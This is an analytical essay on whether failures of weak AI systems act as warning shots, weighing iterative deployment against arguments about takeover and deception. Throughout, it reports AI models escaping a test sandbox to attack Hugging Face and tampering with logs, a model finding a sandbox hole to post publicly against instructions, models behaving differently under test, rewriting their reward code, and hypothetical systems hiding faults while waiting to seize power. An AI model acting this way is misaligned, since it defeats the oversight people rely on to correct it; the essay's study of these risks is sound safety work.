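# Large harms from weak AI systems as warning shots

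## What is a warning shot, and why does it matter whether weak AI systems can cause one?

In AI safety, a warning shot is a failure short of catastrophe that gives people reason and time to prevent a worse one. The phrase comes from gunnery, where a ship fires across another's bow, intending to miss. Researchers have debated such events since at least 2020, mostly as hypotheticals. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people were calling the incident a warning shot. By late August, OpenAI was using the phrase too (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

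Warning shots matter because the companies that build AI release it in steps and expect to learn from what goes wrong. Whether that plan is sound depends partly on which failures come first, how much damage they do, and what people can learn from them.

### Learning by release, and the objection to it

Iterative deployment is the policy of releasing AI systems in steps of increasing capability and correcting each one based on what its use reveals. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, is the fullest statement of this policy. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly any cognitive task as well as a person, to arrive suddenly. If it does, developers can only practice for its arrival, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI did this when it withheld GPT-2, an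 early text generator, for fear of misuse. By 2025, it instead expected a long series of increasingly useful systems. In that case, developers make the next system safe by studying the current one in use, and the public has time to adapt.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one turn of this loop. The company gave some of its staff monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one experiment, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's rules, which were to post publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the software enclosure meant to block outside access, and then posted. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this kind of behaviour. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added a monitor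 that checks a whole run of actions instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier episodes, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor.

Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the 2025 statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless somebody had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In the statement, OpenAI does foresee models whose risks outweigh their benefits, which it might confine to secure settings or trusted users. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, went further and promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. Even OpenAI, the main champion of iterative deployment, therefore accepts a limit on it, but recognising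 that limit before crossing it is harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in his essay *AGI Ruin* that alignment (getting a system to pursue what its makers intend) has to succeed on the "first critical try", meaning the first time anyone runs a system at a dangerous level of intelligence. He says a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone, so nobody could try again.

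Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but he doubts that it carries over to more capable ones. Some problems may never appear at safe levels of capability, and others may return after an early patch has suppressed them. His example is a system that deliberately looks more aligned than it is in order to deceive its programmers. If we assume, for lack of better knowledge, that this problem appears midway through the sequence, then about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first arise naturally only after it does. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the lethal ones, produce them, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise naturally.

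The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses this argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He places the critical moment at the first point when AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, whether one system acted alone, several acted together, or many seized power separately in the same period. That point depends on the rest of the world as well as on the AI, so good defences and widely distributed power delay it. Until then, people can learn from failures, including failed attempts at takeover.

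The lack of a second chance is not alarming by itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water could be poisoned. People have also got hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising at lower stakes in conditions close enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the worry should be about the further claim that no such practice is available with AI, for instance because the systems would be working against the tests. The two sides can therefore agree about the first critical try and still disagree about how valuable an earlier failure would be.

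This question depends on the distinction between weak and dangerous systems. A weak system is an automated system that could not resist correction or gain lasting control even if it tried. A dangerous system is capable enough that a failure in its aims could be irreversible. A few lines of control code are weak in this sense, and a model that proves theorems may be too.

### Does weak mean harmless?

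Weak AI systems can still be harmful. Iterative deployment looks low-risk if early systems are too weak to cause large failures, because developers can learn from small failures and stop before larger ones occur.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, made much the same assumption and expected few warnings of this sort. He saw only a narrow band between systems too stupid to do damage that would scare people and systems too smart to fail at a takeover, and he thought a system inside the band would probably realise it was there and wait. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked in reply whether the band is narrow for humans. Perhaps it is if the test is taking over a country, but plenty of humans fall inside it if the test is killing a lot of people or frightening everyone who hears about it.

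The decoupling claim, which contradicts this assumption, is that the damage a failure does depends more on where a system is used and what it is connected to than on how capable it is. The Hugging Face attack had limited immediate consequences, but Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

If weak AI systems can cause large harms, Kokotajlo's band is wide, and it may include a fair number of highly visible disasters that humanity survives. People may then learn the early lessons through serious harm. If a disaster is large because of its surroundings, they may also learn more about those surroundings than about the AI system.

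### What counts as a warning shot

People in this debate use "warning shot" in different ways, and whether a disaster involving simple software counts as one depends on the definition.

Kokotajlo defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, much more worried about existential risk from AI (the risk that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity). He then specified that more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time must change their minds. His example was a system about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets no further than North Korea.

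Christiano thought this standard was too high. He said that COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning shot for pandemics, and that likely no future event would meet it for any existential risk. He expected more ordinary events: AI employees that embezzle, AI assistants that threaten and manipulate their users, and an occasional high-profile incident that makes it clear to most people that there is a serious problem. Kokotajlo conceded that events that persuade a tenth of the sceptics were worth looking at, and that a string of smaller failures could have the same effect as one big one.

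AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) defines a warning shot as "a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by increasing concern about future catastrophes". The definition, taken from an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, excludes any event without large-scale harm, however instructive. Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would not qualify, since AI Impacts rates its harm as too small to measure. AI Impacts also uses a broader term, "warning sign", for anything that raises concern about an existential risk. According to the EA Forum, even an exceptionally persuasive book could be a warning sign. A "trigger event", a phrase from the theory of protest, is a shocking and well-publicised incident that vividly exposes a social problem. AI Impacts acknowledges that people use all these terms inconsistently.

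Carlsmith uses "warning shot" only for misaligned power-seeking by comparatively weak AI systems that still understand enough about themselves and their situation to plan. Examples include lying to humans, breaking out of a contained environment and getting resources without permission. His definition doesn't depend on how much harm results or how the public reacts. Researchers might even provoke such behaviour deliberately in a controlled setting, so a warning shot in this sense may hurt nobody.

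A simple flight-control program on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The crashes roughly fit the description of a trigger event. However, they do not meet Kokotajlo's test because they did not convert most sceptics about AI takeover, the AI Impacts definition because they were not a global catastrophe, or Carlsmith's definition because the program was not seeking power.

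The three definitions give different answers when the disaster is larger. If an equally simple program in a missile-warning network mistook a flock of birds for an attack and set off a nuclear exchange that killed tens of millions, AI Impacts would count it as a warning shot, provided the survivors worried more about later catastrophes. For Kokotajlo, it depends on whether sceptics would draw a conclusion about AI, and they might just as well draw one about missiles. Carlsmith's definition excludes it however many people die. The incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox to post on GitHub comes close to meeting Carlsmith's definition but doesn't meet the other two.

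It is more practical to define a warning shot more loosely than any of these, as a failure short of catastrophe that gives people reason and time to prevent a worse one, where "catastrophe" means a loss that nobody can reverse. If warning shots are by definition events that change sceptics' minds, nobody can investigate whether they do. Limiting them to cases of power-seeking would exclude failures of simple software before anyone has looked at what people learned from them. The looser definition leaves both questions open to evidence. It also includes near misses, which are failures that could have caused serious harm but did not.

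### Faulty release and faulty aims

A failure's severity is separate from its type. Some failures come from poor deployment hygiene, which means neglecting ordinary practices of safe release such as testing, staged rollout, limited permissions, monitoring, human review and keeping a way to switch the system off. Others are alignment failures, in which the system competently pursues something its developers did not intend.

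The word "competently" matters here because looser definitions of misalignment are very broad. OpenAI counts as misaligned any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent, which would include many ordinary bugs. Lehane is closer to the narrower sense, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, though it need not be conscious or malicious.

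| | Fault mainly in deployment | Fault mainly in the system's aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | Air Canada's chatbot | The Hugging Face attack |
| **Large harm** | The Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Facebook's engagement ranking in Myanmar |

The bottom right cell is the hardest to fill, and its entry is open to dispute because Facebook did choose engagement as the target and people disagree about how much of the violence the ranking caused. Most real failures involve both sorts of fault. In the Hugging Face case, the models attacked a company nobody had told them to attack, and the test environment failed to contain them. One way to sort such cases is to imagine the hygiene fixed and ask what would still have gone wrong. A better container would have protected Hugging Face, but the models would presumably still have looked for a way out.

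### What a useful warning has to do

A warning helps against the later danger only if it comes in time and people notice it, learn something true about that danger from it, and act on it.

The timing of a warning shot determines how long people have to respond before someone builds a dangerous system. Several years allow for research, legislation and perhaps a treaty, while a few months might allow for little more than a product recall. Early failures are also easier to contain, which is why Carlsmith prefers them.

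A warning shot can easily go unnoticed when the harm is slight. People may disagree about whether an incident was a warning shot or a minor bug, soon patched, and a near miss by definition causes no serious damage that would settle the question.

Even a warning shot that everyone notices can mislead people. Carlsmith gives the example of developers who penalise a system for lying and may end up with one that avoids only the lies they can detect. Its record improves, but the underlying fault remains. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour gets caught. People could then mistake a lack of detected misbehaviour for safety.

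People may not act on a warning shot even if they draw the right lesson from it. Developers may see the problem and not know how to solve it, or may press on because they think a rival will. In "Will there be warning shots?", on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say it is hard to predict whether major alarming events will come at all. They are more confident that people are not prepared to take full advantage of such events.

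A large harm clearly makes an event easier to notice and may prompt action, but it is much less clear that it helps people learn the relevant lesson. Nobody could overlook the 737 MAX crashes, and regulators grounded the aircraft, but the flight-control program had no hidden aims for an investigator to find. The Hugging Face attack was directly relevant to what AI systems will do to reach a goal, although its immediate damage was limited.

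## Does it help or hurt the case for iterative deployment that weak systems can do large harm?

The case for iterative deployment is easiest to examine as an argument with four premises:

1. Weaker AI systems will fail in noticeable ways before anyone builds a dangerous one.
2. The damage from those failures will be bounded, so that people can absorb it and carry on.
3. The failures will be informative about what could go wrong with a dangerous system.
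4. People will respond, either by fixing the problem or by holding off until they can.

If all four are true of the same failures, releasing systems in steps is a reasonable way to find the faults that matter before one of them does irreversible harm. It would not help much if some failures did little harm, others were instructive, and people reacted only to a third group.

If weak systems can do large harm, early and conspicuous failures are more likely, but a system's weakness is no longer a good reason to expect the damage to be small, and it was the main one. Even then, people may or may not learn the right lesson from these failures or act on it.

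### How defenders have put the case

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, gave most of this argument in 2020. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) quotes his version and then disputes it. Garfinkel reasoned that if progress is gradual and badly aimed systems are a real problem, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then "presumably or hopefully" stop building systems that kept failing so horribly, and they would have time to work on solutions. He granted that there were no examples yet. Garfinkel stated three of the premises but only implied the bound on damage, since he expected signs before things were out of hand but did not discuss how much harm those signs might involve.

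OpenAI has restated its case for iterative deployment several times, adding conditions each time. Its 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* already said that the company would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In *Our principles*, from April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had figured out. He traced the strategy to GPT-2, when the worry about releasing the model turned out to be misplaced. But he also wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that there may be periods when developers must work with governments and other AI projects to solve serious problems before going further.

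By the autumn the conditions had moved to an earlier stage, training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if needed, and that broader interventions were also required. On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want AI labs to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each step up.

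These proposals still proceed in steps, but in a different order. In the 2025 statement, a company releases a system, watches what goes wrong and improves the next one. Under the newer proposals, developers need some of the evidence before they continue training. That seems sensible, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test and not after a release. It also suggests that OpenAI no longer thinks the four premises are enough on their own.

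### The narrow band

Kokotajlo's argument about the narrow band is an objection to the first premise. A system inside the band would have good reason to wait, because a failed attempt would alert people and get it shut down, while a later attempt might succeed. So the first serious attempt people see could well succeed.

Kokotajlo thought the most plausible exception was a system inside the band that had little to gain from waiting. It might attempt escape and conquest with only a 1% chance of success, get part of the way and fail. Kokotajlo put the probability of something like this happening at about 5%.

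A system could end up in that position in a few ways. If its developers are about to replace it with a system that has different goals, waiting means losing its only chance. A system built to care only about the next hour has no reason to wait for a better opportunity next year. A system could also be very capable in some respects and oblivious in others, and destroy a data centre without recognising that it was running there.

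Christiano doubted that the band is narrow, and he also questioned the argument's assumption about AI motives. If every misaligned system wants to take over the world, then a failed takeover is the only frightening thing anyone could observe. Christiano put the chance of such uniform motives at perhaps 10–20%. He thought it more likely that many systems would fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice and then cover up the failure, since a system that wants some money, or wants to avoid a task, does not need to wait until it can defeat humanity. AI soldiers might desert, for example.

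In his reply, Christiano also conceded that he expected developers to eliminate these failures gradually until only those involving patient, treacherous systems were left. Whether the earlier failures had served as a warning would depend entirely on how far people were willing to generalise, for example from an assistant that embezzles to one that behaves perfectly for years because it is waiting for an opportunity.

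### What weak systems add, and what they leave out

Both sides of that exchange were discussing systems that pursue something their makers did not intend. Christiano said so, and added that other scary consequences of AI would probably get people's attention too. Most large harms from weak systems are among those other consequences.

Kokotajlo's argument from strategic patience gives no reason to expect failures of weak systems to be rare or late, because a simple program cannot bide its time. A billing program with a bad rule applies it to the first customer who fits, without estimating whether this is a good moment. If harm is decoupled from capability, such a program only has to be connected to something important to do frightening damage.

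Accidents with weak systems do not involve an attempt to gain power. Carlsmith contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown with the damage from an agent that works to gain and keep power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and hard to stop from spreading, but it is not trying to spread or to outwit the people containing it. A failed bid for power would show people that power-seeking systems exist, how they operate and which defences held. An accident with a billing program or an autopilot shows none of this, even if it does far more damage.

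Large harm from weak systems would support the premise that failures come first, but partly by changing which failures the premise is about. Garfinkel expected early signs of systems' goals diverging from what people wanted. A disaster caused by a weak system may come early, as the premise predicts, without showing any such sign.

### Does gradual progress guarantee a warning?

Kokotajlo's conclusion does not need a sudden jump in capability, because systems could improve smoothly without any of them trying something and failing along the way.

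Even if AI abilities improve smoothly, the first takeover attempt may come only when the system is likely to win. This would happen if systems became good at deceiving people, and at judging whether a takeover would succeed, before they became able to take over. By the time a system was strong enough for a takeover to be worth considering, it could already tell that it should wait and hide that it was waiting. Similarly, discontent may build up on a ship for months without the captain noticing until the morning the crew takes over, because sailors who can organise a mutiny can also keep quiet until they have the numbers.

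Carlsmith gives a reason why the abilities might mature in that order. The awareness that lets an AI agent see the benefits of power in the real world may be closely related to the awareness that lets it foresee and avoid the consequences of getting caught. If so, systems might misbehave openly only briefly or not at all, even while general capability rises gradually.

Human behaviour is the best evidence on the other side. People are quite good at deception and at judging their chances, yet they deceive each other all the time for far less than control of a country. They embezzle and run Ponzi schemes, and a fair number get caught. It would be odd if AI systems with a variety of unintended goals never did the same.

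It would be less odd if those systems were all alike. Companies might run millions of copies of a few models, or use one generation of models to help build the next, which then inherits a fault in their goals. A misaligned system would then have less reason to act early, since its successors would have much the same goals, and the systems could wait and act together. But developers also adapt a general model to very different jobs, which may change the goals it pursues, and nobody has shown that misaligned goals would be the same across models.

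Much of this dispute is about what sort of warning people have in mind. If progress is gradual, people will probably see AI systems do some lying and take some unauthorised actions, and by July 2026 OpenAI was reporting a model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions. Gradual progress is a much weaker reason to expect a failed takeover attempt. Someone who thinks that only a failed takeover attempt would make governments and companies cautious can accept that progress is gradual and still expect no adequate warning.

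Another question is what "gradual" is measured against. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that OpenAI never made clear what it meant by continuous progress, and that its plan relies on unproven assumptions that it should take responsibility for proving.

*Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of an AGI safety report, gives a more exact definition, which assumes no large jumps in general capability as long as computing power and research effort increase continuously. This doesn't limit how fast capability can grow over time. If AI takes over much of the research, effort could rise so steeply that people would have very little time to notice a problem and react, even if progress stayed continuous. Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement, where AI systems increasingly drive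 their own development.

Suppose ten steps of improvement separate the first alarming failure from the first dangerous system. People have five years to respond if each step takes six months, but less than five months if each takes two weeks. The number of iterations is the same in both cases, but only the first leaves much time to pass a new law or pursue a new line of research.

### The overconfidence argument

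A more hopeful argument is that the first AI systems to act against their developers will tend to fail, because they will tend to be the ones that most overestimate their chances of success. AI systems will make mistakes about those chances, and the ones that underestimate them will wait. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Systems with bad judgement are probably also less capable in general, which would make failure even more likely.

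As a made-up example, suppose a hundred different systems each have a 10% chance of success, and each acts only if it estimates its chance at 50% or more. If all the estimates are accurate, no system acts and people get no warning. If the estimates vary and five come out above 50%, those five act, and the first to do so has a 90% chance of failing. People would then very probably get the sort of warning that Kokotajlo thought unlikely.

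With the same numbers, the risk depends heavily on how people respond to the first failure. If they ignore it and the other four systems also try, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is about 41%, assuming the attempts are independent.

Developers complicate the argument because they also select which attempts get through. They test and monitor their systems and will mostly catch the clumsy attempts, so the first attempt to succeed will come from a system capable enough to get past them. The better developers are at stopping early attempts, and the more slowly their defences fall behind, the more capable that system will be. Commercial incentives have a similar effect. As Carlsmith points out, a system that blatantly fails to do what people want is not useful, so even careless companies are unlikely to deploy it on purpose. The public therefore mostly sees the faults that testing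 missed.

Testing is still worthwhile, because catching an attempt in a laboratory is much better than having it happen outside, and developers can learn from it. But the warning then reaches only a few employees at one company, who decide whether to share it.

The number of independent estimates matters too, because a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If the model is overconfident, its copies may fail early and together, which would be hard to miss, but if it is cautious, there may be no early attempt.

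Overconfident systems and weak ones therefore support the first premise in different ways. Overconfidence could lead to the failed attempts that would be most relevant to the later danger, but nobody can count on it. Harms from weak systems are more likely but much less relevant.

### Is the damage bounded?

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote that the more power an AI has, the bigger the potential consequences. An AI can have power because it is intelligent or because people have connected it to many things. The second kind of power doesn't require progress in AI, so even a system that isn't very intelligent could have large consequences.

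A program that makes a serious error once in a million uses will make one about every 27 years at a hundred uses a day, but about a thousand every day at a billion uses a day, with no change to its code. The harm from each error depends on the setting, since a wrong number is a nuisance in a restaurant booking but may be fatal in a drug dose. The total harm also depends on how long it takes somebody to notice and switch the program off. A more capable system may well make fewer errors, so over some range improvement could reduce the harm from each use while encouraging people to use the system in riskier settings.

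A system's weakness still limits the harm in one way. By definition, a weak system cannot resist correction, so people can turn it off once they know what is happening. But they may not be able to reverse what it has already done. Deaths are permanent, and if the missile-warning program sets off a nuclear exchange, switching it off afterwards would not help. The argument for iterative deployment does not strictly need early failures to be small. It only needs people to recover from them well enough to do better next time, but a system's weakness does not guarantee that either.

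This is a problem for the most explicit recent defence of accepting some damage, which Altman gave in an interview with Politico in October 2026. Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”* (2026) reports his argument that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, adds that he thinks society should accept limited and understandable bad outcomes in return for the benefits and for people's freedom, but that a devastating catastrophe must not happen even once. Altman would therefore put restrictions and testing requirements only on frontier models, and he opposes licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some bad things happen as a result.

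That is a reasonable place to draw the line if the worry is a system people cannot control, but it is a poor guide to how large accidents will be. A model two generations old may be running in more places than the newest one, with more permissions and less supervision, because people have got used to it. To know whether its failures will be limited, somebody has to check what it is connected to.

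OpenAI's account of its long-running model supports this. The company credits the recovery to limits and monitoring, which were deployment choices. The model itself was persistent enough to find holes that earlier models had missed. OpenAI also warned that as models take on longer and more complex tasks, failures that tests miss may have greater consequences.

Iterative deployment can therefore keep its second premise, but only if someone makes it true each time through deployment hygiene. A developer can do this inside its own offices, but it has much less control over a customer who connects the model to a hospital's systems, and perhaps none over someone who downloads the model and runs it privately. Brundage's complaint in Fortune about where OpenAI puts the burden of proof also becomes more serious. Waiting for proof of danger does little harm if the first failure is bound to be minor,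 but otherwise it may mean waiting until a disaster has happened.

### Will people learn from it and respond?

Even OpenAI, in its 2025 statement, describes insights from earlier models or different training methods as useful but not definitive for future models. Decoupling is another reason for caution, because if the size of a disaster depends mostly on the setting, it does not measure how badly the system's aims were off. How much any one failure should change beliefs about alignment depends on its details.

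Without evidence of what governments and companies have done after such harms, it is hard to say more than Garfinkel does, which is that people will "presumably or hopefully" respond. Large harm does give them a stronger motive. Carlsmith thinks frightening or high-profile failures could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and even large-scale bans that would seem out of the question in calmer times. But Carlsmith also notes that a safer method may cost more or produce a less capable system, which puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage unless its rivals adopt the method too.

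Decoupling also affects who responds. After an accident in a hospital, the investigators will mostly be hospital managers and medical regulators. If a bad connection between two systems caused the deaths, they should fix the connection, and they might require the same fix in every other hospital. That would be a good response to the accident, but it would give an AI company no particular reason to change how it trains its next model.

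## How much can such a failure tell us about alignment?

A failure is evidence that alignment is hard only to the extent that it was more likely to happen if alignment is hard than if it is easy. "Hard" here means that ordinary training tends to leave capable systems with aims their developers did not intend, and "easy" means that it mostly does not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on the difference. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives the new odds:

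odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves a person's beliefs where they were, however shocking the event.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Patients then die after a hospital installs an AI system that sets drug doses. Careless installation explains most accidents of this sort, and people install things carelessly whether alignment is hard or easy. The observer therefore gives the accident a 30% probability if alignment is hard and 28% if it is easy. By Bayes' rule, the accident raises the observer's estimate that alignment is hard from 50% to about 51.7%.

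Now suppose that a model in a well-secured test deceives its testers to reach a goal nobody gave it. The observer gives this a probability of 0.30 if alignment is hard and 0.05 if it is easy. The likelihood ratio of 6 raises the observer's probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 85.7%.

More accidents like the hospital one add little evidence. Ten independent accidents have a combined likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises the observer's probability to about 67%, and it would take 26 to match the one deception. If all ten hospitals bought the same faulty product, the accidents are not independent, and together they may count for little more than one.

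This calculation leaves out the number of deaths, which would matter only if a large death toll were more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If harm is decoupled from capability, a large toll is about equally likely under both, so it cancels out. Someone who rejects decoupling could reasonably treat the size of a disaster as evidence, because it might suggest a competent system working against people.

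People who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about its inputs, especially the probability of a failure if alignment is easy. On the companion site to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the world has mostly shrugged at AI systems that lied or tried to escape. They think this is partly because the behaviour was infrequent and happened in contrived laboratory scenarios, where the models may have been playing a role. Each of these explanations makes the misbehaviour less surprising if alignment is easy. If they persuade the observer to raise that probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the same deception moves the observer's belief that alignment is hard only to 60%.

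### What a deeper investigation adds

We can still learn more from large harms than from small ones, because people investigate them more thoroughly. Governments and companies spend months investigating a disaster, but not a chatbot's mistake with a restaurant booking. Those investigations may establish the cause of a failure that was ambiguous at first.

In the hospital example, suppose careless installation accounts for 0.27 of both the 0.30 and the 0.28, and the remaining 0.03 and 0.01 come from a system pursuing something its developers did not intend. If investigators find careless installation, the observer goes back to 50%. If they find an unintended aim, the ratio is 3 and the observer moves to 75%. The death toll still isn't part of the calculation, but it leads people to fund the investigation that shows which ratio to use. Even if alignment is hard, though, nine out of ten such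 investigations will find careless installation.

Accidents also give engineers real failures to study, including combinations of causes that nobody would have thought to test. Governments don't need another crash to persuade them that aircraft should be safe, but investigators still learn from each crash how to prevent the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit such detailed knowledge with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They doubt that AI developers can learn from failures in the same way.

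### The comparison with Apollo 1

Their main example is the fire that killed the three crew members of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. According to Time's *Space Blind Spot*, the review board investigated for ten weeks with 1,500 technicians and wrote about 3,300 pages. NASA later attempted seven Moon landings and succeeded in six.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that NASA learned so much from the fire because its engineers understood every component of the rocket. The engineers traced the fire to a probable source, a silver-plated copper wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line. They also understood how pure oxygen, flammable materials and a hatch that would not open under pressure had made it deadly. When an AI model misbehaves, by contrast, its developer retrains it until the bad behaviour is rare. Nobody can trace the behaviour to a faulty part, because developers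 train these systems rather than design their parts. Yudkowsky and Soares cite sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which was still a problem in August 2025, months after high-profile cases that led to psychosis and suicide.

The board's conclusions complicate the comparison. The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* lists an electrical arc as the most probable cause of the fire but says investigators never conclusively identified a single ignition source. Most of the remedies did not depend on finding one. The board recommended that NASA restrict combustible material in the cabin, make escape quicker and have emergency teams present at hazardous tests. It also found that the organisations responsible had not recognised the test as hazardous.

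After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA could make the spacecraft safer without being sure which wire had sparked, because its engineers knew what any spark would do in a cabin full of oxygen and flammable material. AI developers can often make deployment safer in a similar way. For example, they can remove a model's access to a hospital's records without knowing why it misused them. Correcting a model's aims is harder, because nobody has an equally good theory of which training conditions produce unintended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this gap in understanding, but it limits what people can learn about alignment much more than what they can learn about safe deployment.

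The board also reported that a test fire in a full-scale mock-up had closely reproduced the accident. AI developers can reproduce a failure more easily, since they can copy a model exactly and run the same situation a thousand times. But a model, unlike a fire, may behave differently when it recognises a test. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on AI deception, cites experiments by Fan and colleagues in which models did this, and larger and more capable models did so substantially more often. Reproducing a failure is therefore more trustworthy for weak systems than for capable ones.

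Developers can sometimes trace the cause of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an investigation into a model's odd habit involving goblins. It attributes the habit to reward signals (the scores that training uses to encourage some outputs over others), whose effects had spread to unrelated situations. The investigation also gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for auditing models. It explains how training caused the behaviour, but not what happened inside the model. Goblins are also easy to notice, and an aim that a system has reason to conceal would be much harder to trace this way.

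Investigators also need good records and access. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents in the Hugging Face case had tried to tamper with logs. When the report was posted on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that OpenAI had set extremely restrictive terms for access, and wanted AI companies to give outsiders the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes. A large harm might create pressure for such access but does not guarantee it.

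### Why a corrected failure may mislead

People learn from failures partly by fixing them and checking whether the fix works. Carlsmith gives several reasons to be careful with this approach when the system can plan and understands its own situation.

A fix may hide the symptom. In Carlsmith's example, penalising lies may produce a system that avoids only detectable lies, and the training may itself teach the system which lies people can detect. A fix can also leave some of the behaviour behind, even when researchers know exactly what they are looking for. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models in a series of environments that were increasingly easy to cheat in. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, the code that scored them, although nobody had trained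 them to do that. They did so in less than 1% of cases in new environments, but neither retraining them against cheating nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The series of environments was artificial, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

Visible failures may also become rarer even if alignment does not improve, because more capable systems are better at predicting what people will catch. Carlsmith compares early AI deception to the lies children tell, which adults easily spot. Being good at catching children's lies doesn't help much with catching the lies of an adult who is cleverer than you. A deceptive system would also have a reason to make people think they had solved deception.

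A flight-control program can't work out which errors the regulator is looking for, so if engineers fix it and test it thoroughly, a good record is fairly good evidence that it works. People who have mostly dealt with failures of weak systems may therefore learn to trust a good record, and that habit will mislead them when later systems can work out what the regulator is looking for.

Some failures cannot appear in weak systems. A system cannot behave well in testing while planning to seek power after release unless it understands the difference between testing and release. Carlsmith does not count false information from GPT-3, a 2020 text generator, as a warning of this kind of failure. The fact that GPT-3 never schemed against its testers is not reassuring either, because it would not have done so whether alignment was hard or easy, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

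### A quiet period after a fix

The same arithmetic applies when nothing goes wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer thinks a fix is equally likely to have removed a fault or merely made it less visible, and that a remaining fault would still appear in one week out of ten. Twenty weeks without the fault appearing would be certain if the fix worked but would have a 12% probability if it didn't, so after seeing them the observer should be about 89% confident in the fix.

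Now suppose the system has learned which misbehaviour gets caught, and a remaining fault would appear in only one week out of a hundred. Even if the fault is still there, twenty quiet weeks have an 82% probability, so the observer's confidence that it is gone rises only to 55%. The record is the same as in the earlier case, but it is weaker evidence because this system was less likely to reveal a remaining fault.

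A quiet period shows that a particular visible failure has become less common under the conditions so far, which may be what matters to the people who were being harmed. It is weaker evidence about other conditions, especially those in which the system would have more to gain from misbehaving. A misaligned system waiting for a better opportunity might behave well long after its release. Carlsmith adds that such a system could decide to act later, for instance if other misaligned systems had already thrown society into disorder. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the general point that good behaviour alone becomes a weaker signal of alignment as systems become more capable.

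Developers can make a quiet period more informative by looking for the fault in places other than the one they fixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of AI evaluation, recommends reporting whether reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the measure, without doing the intended job) persists once the loophole is closed. If a model moves on to another loophole, closing the first did not remove its tendency to look for them.

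### Is greater capability the cure?

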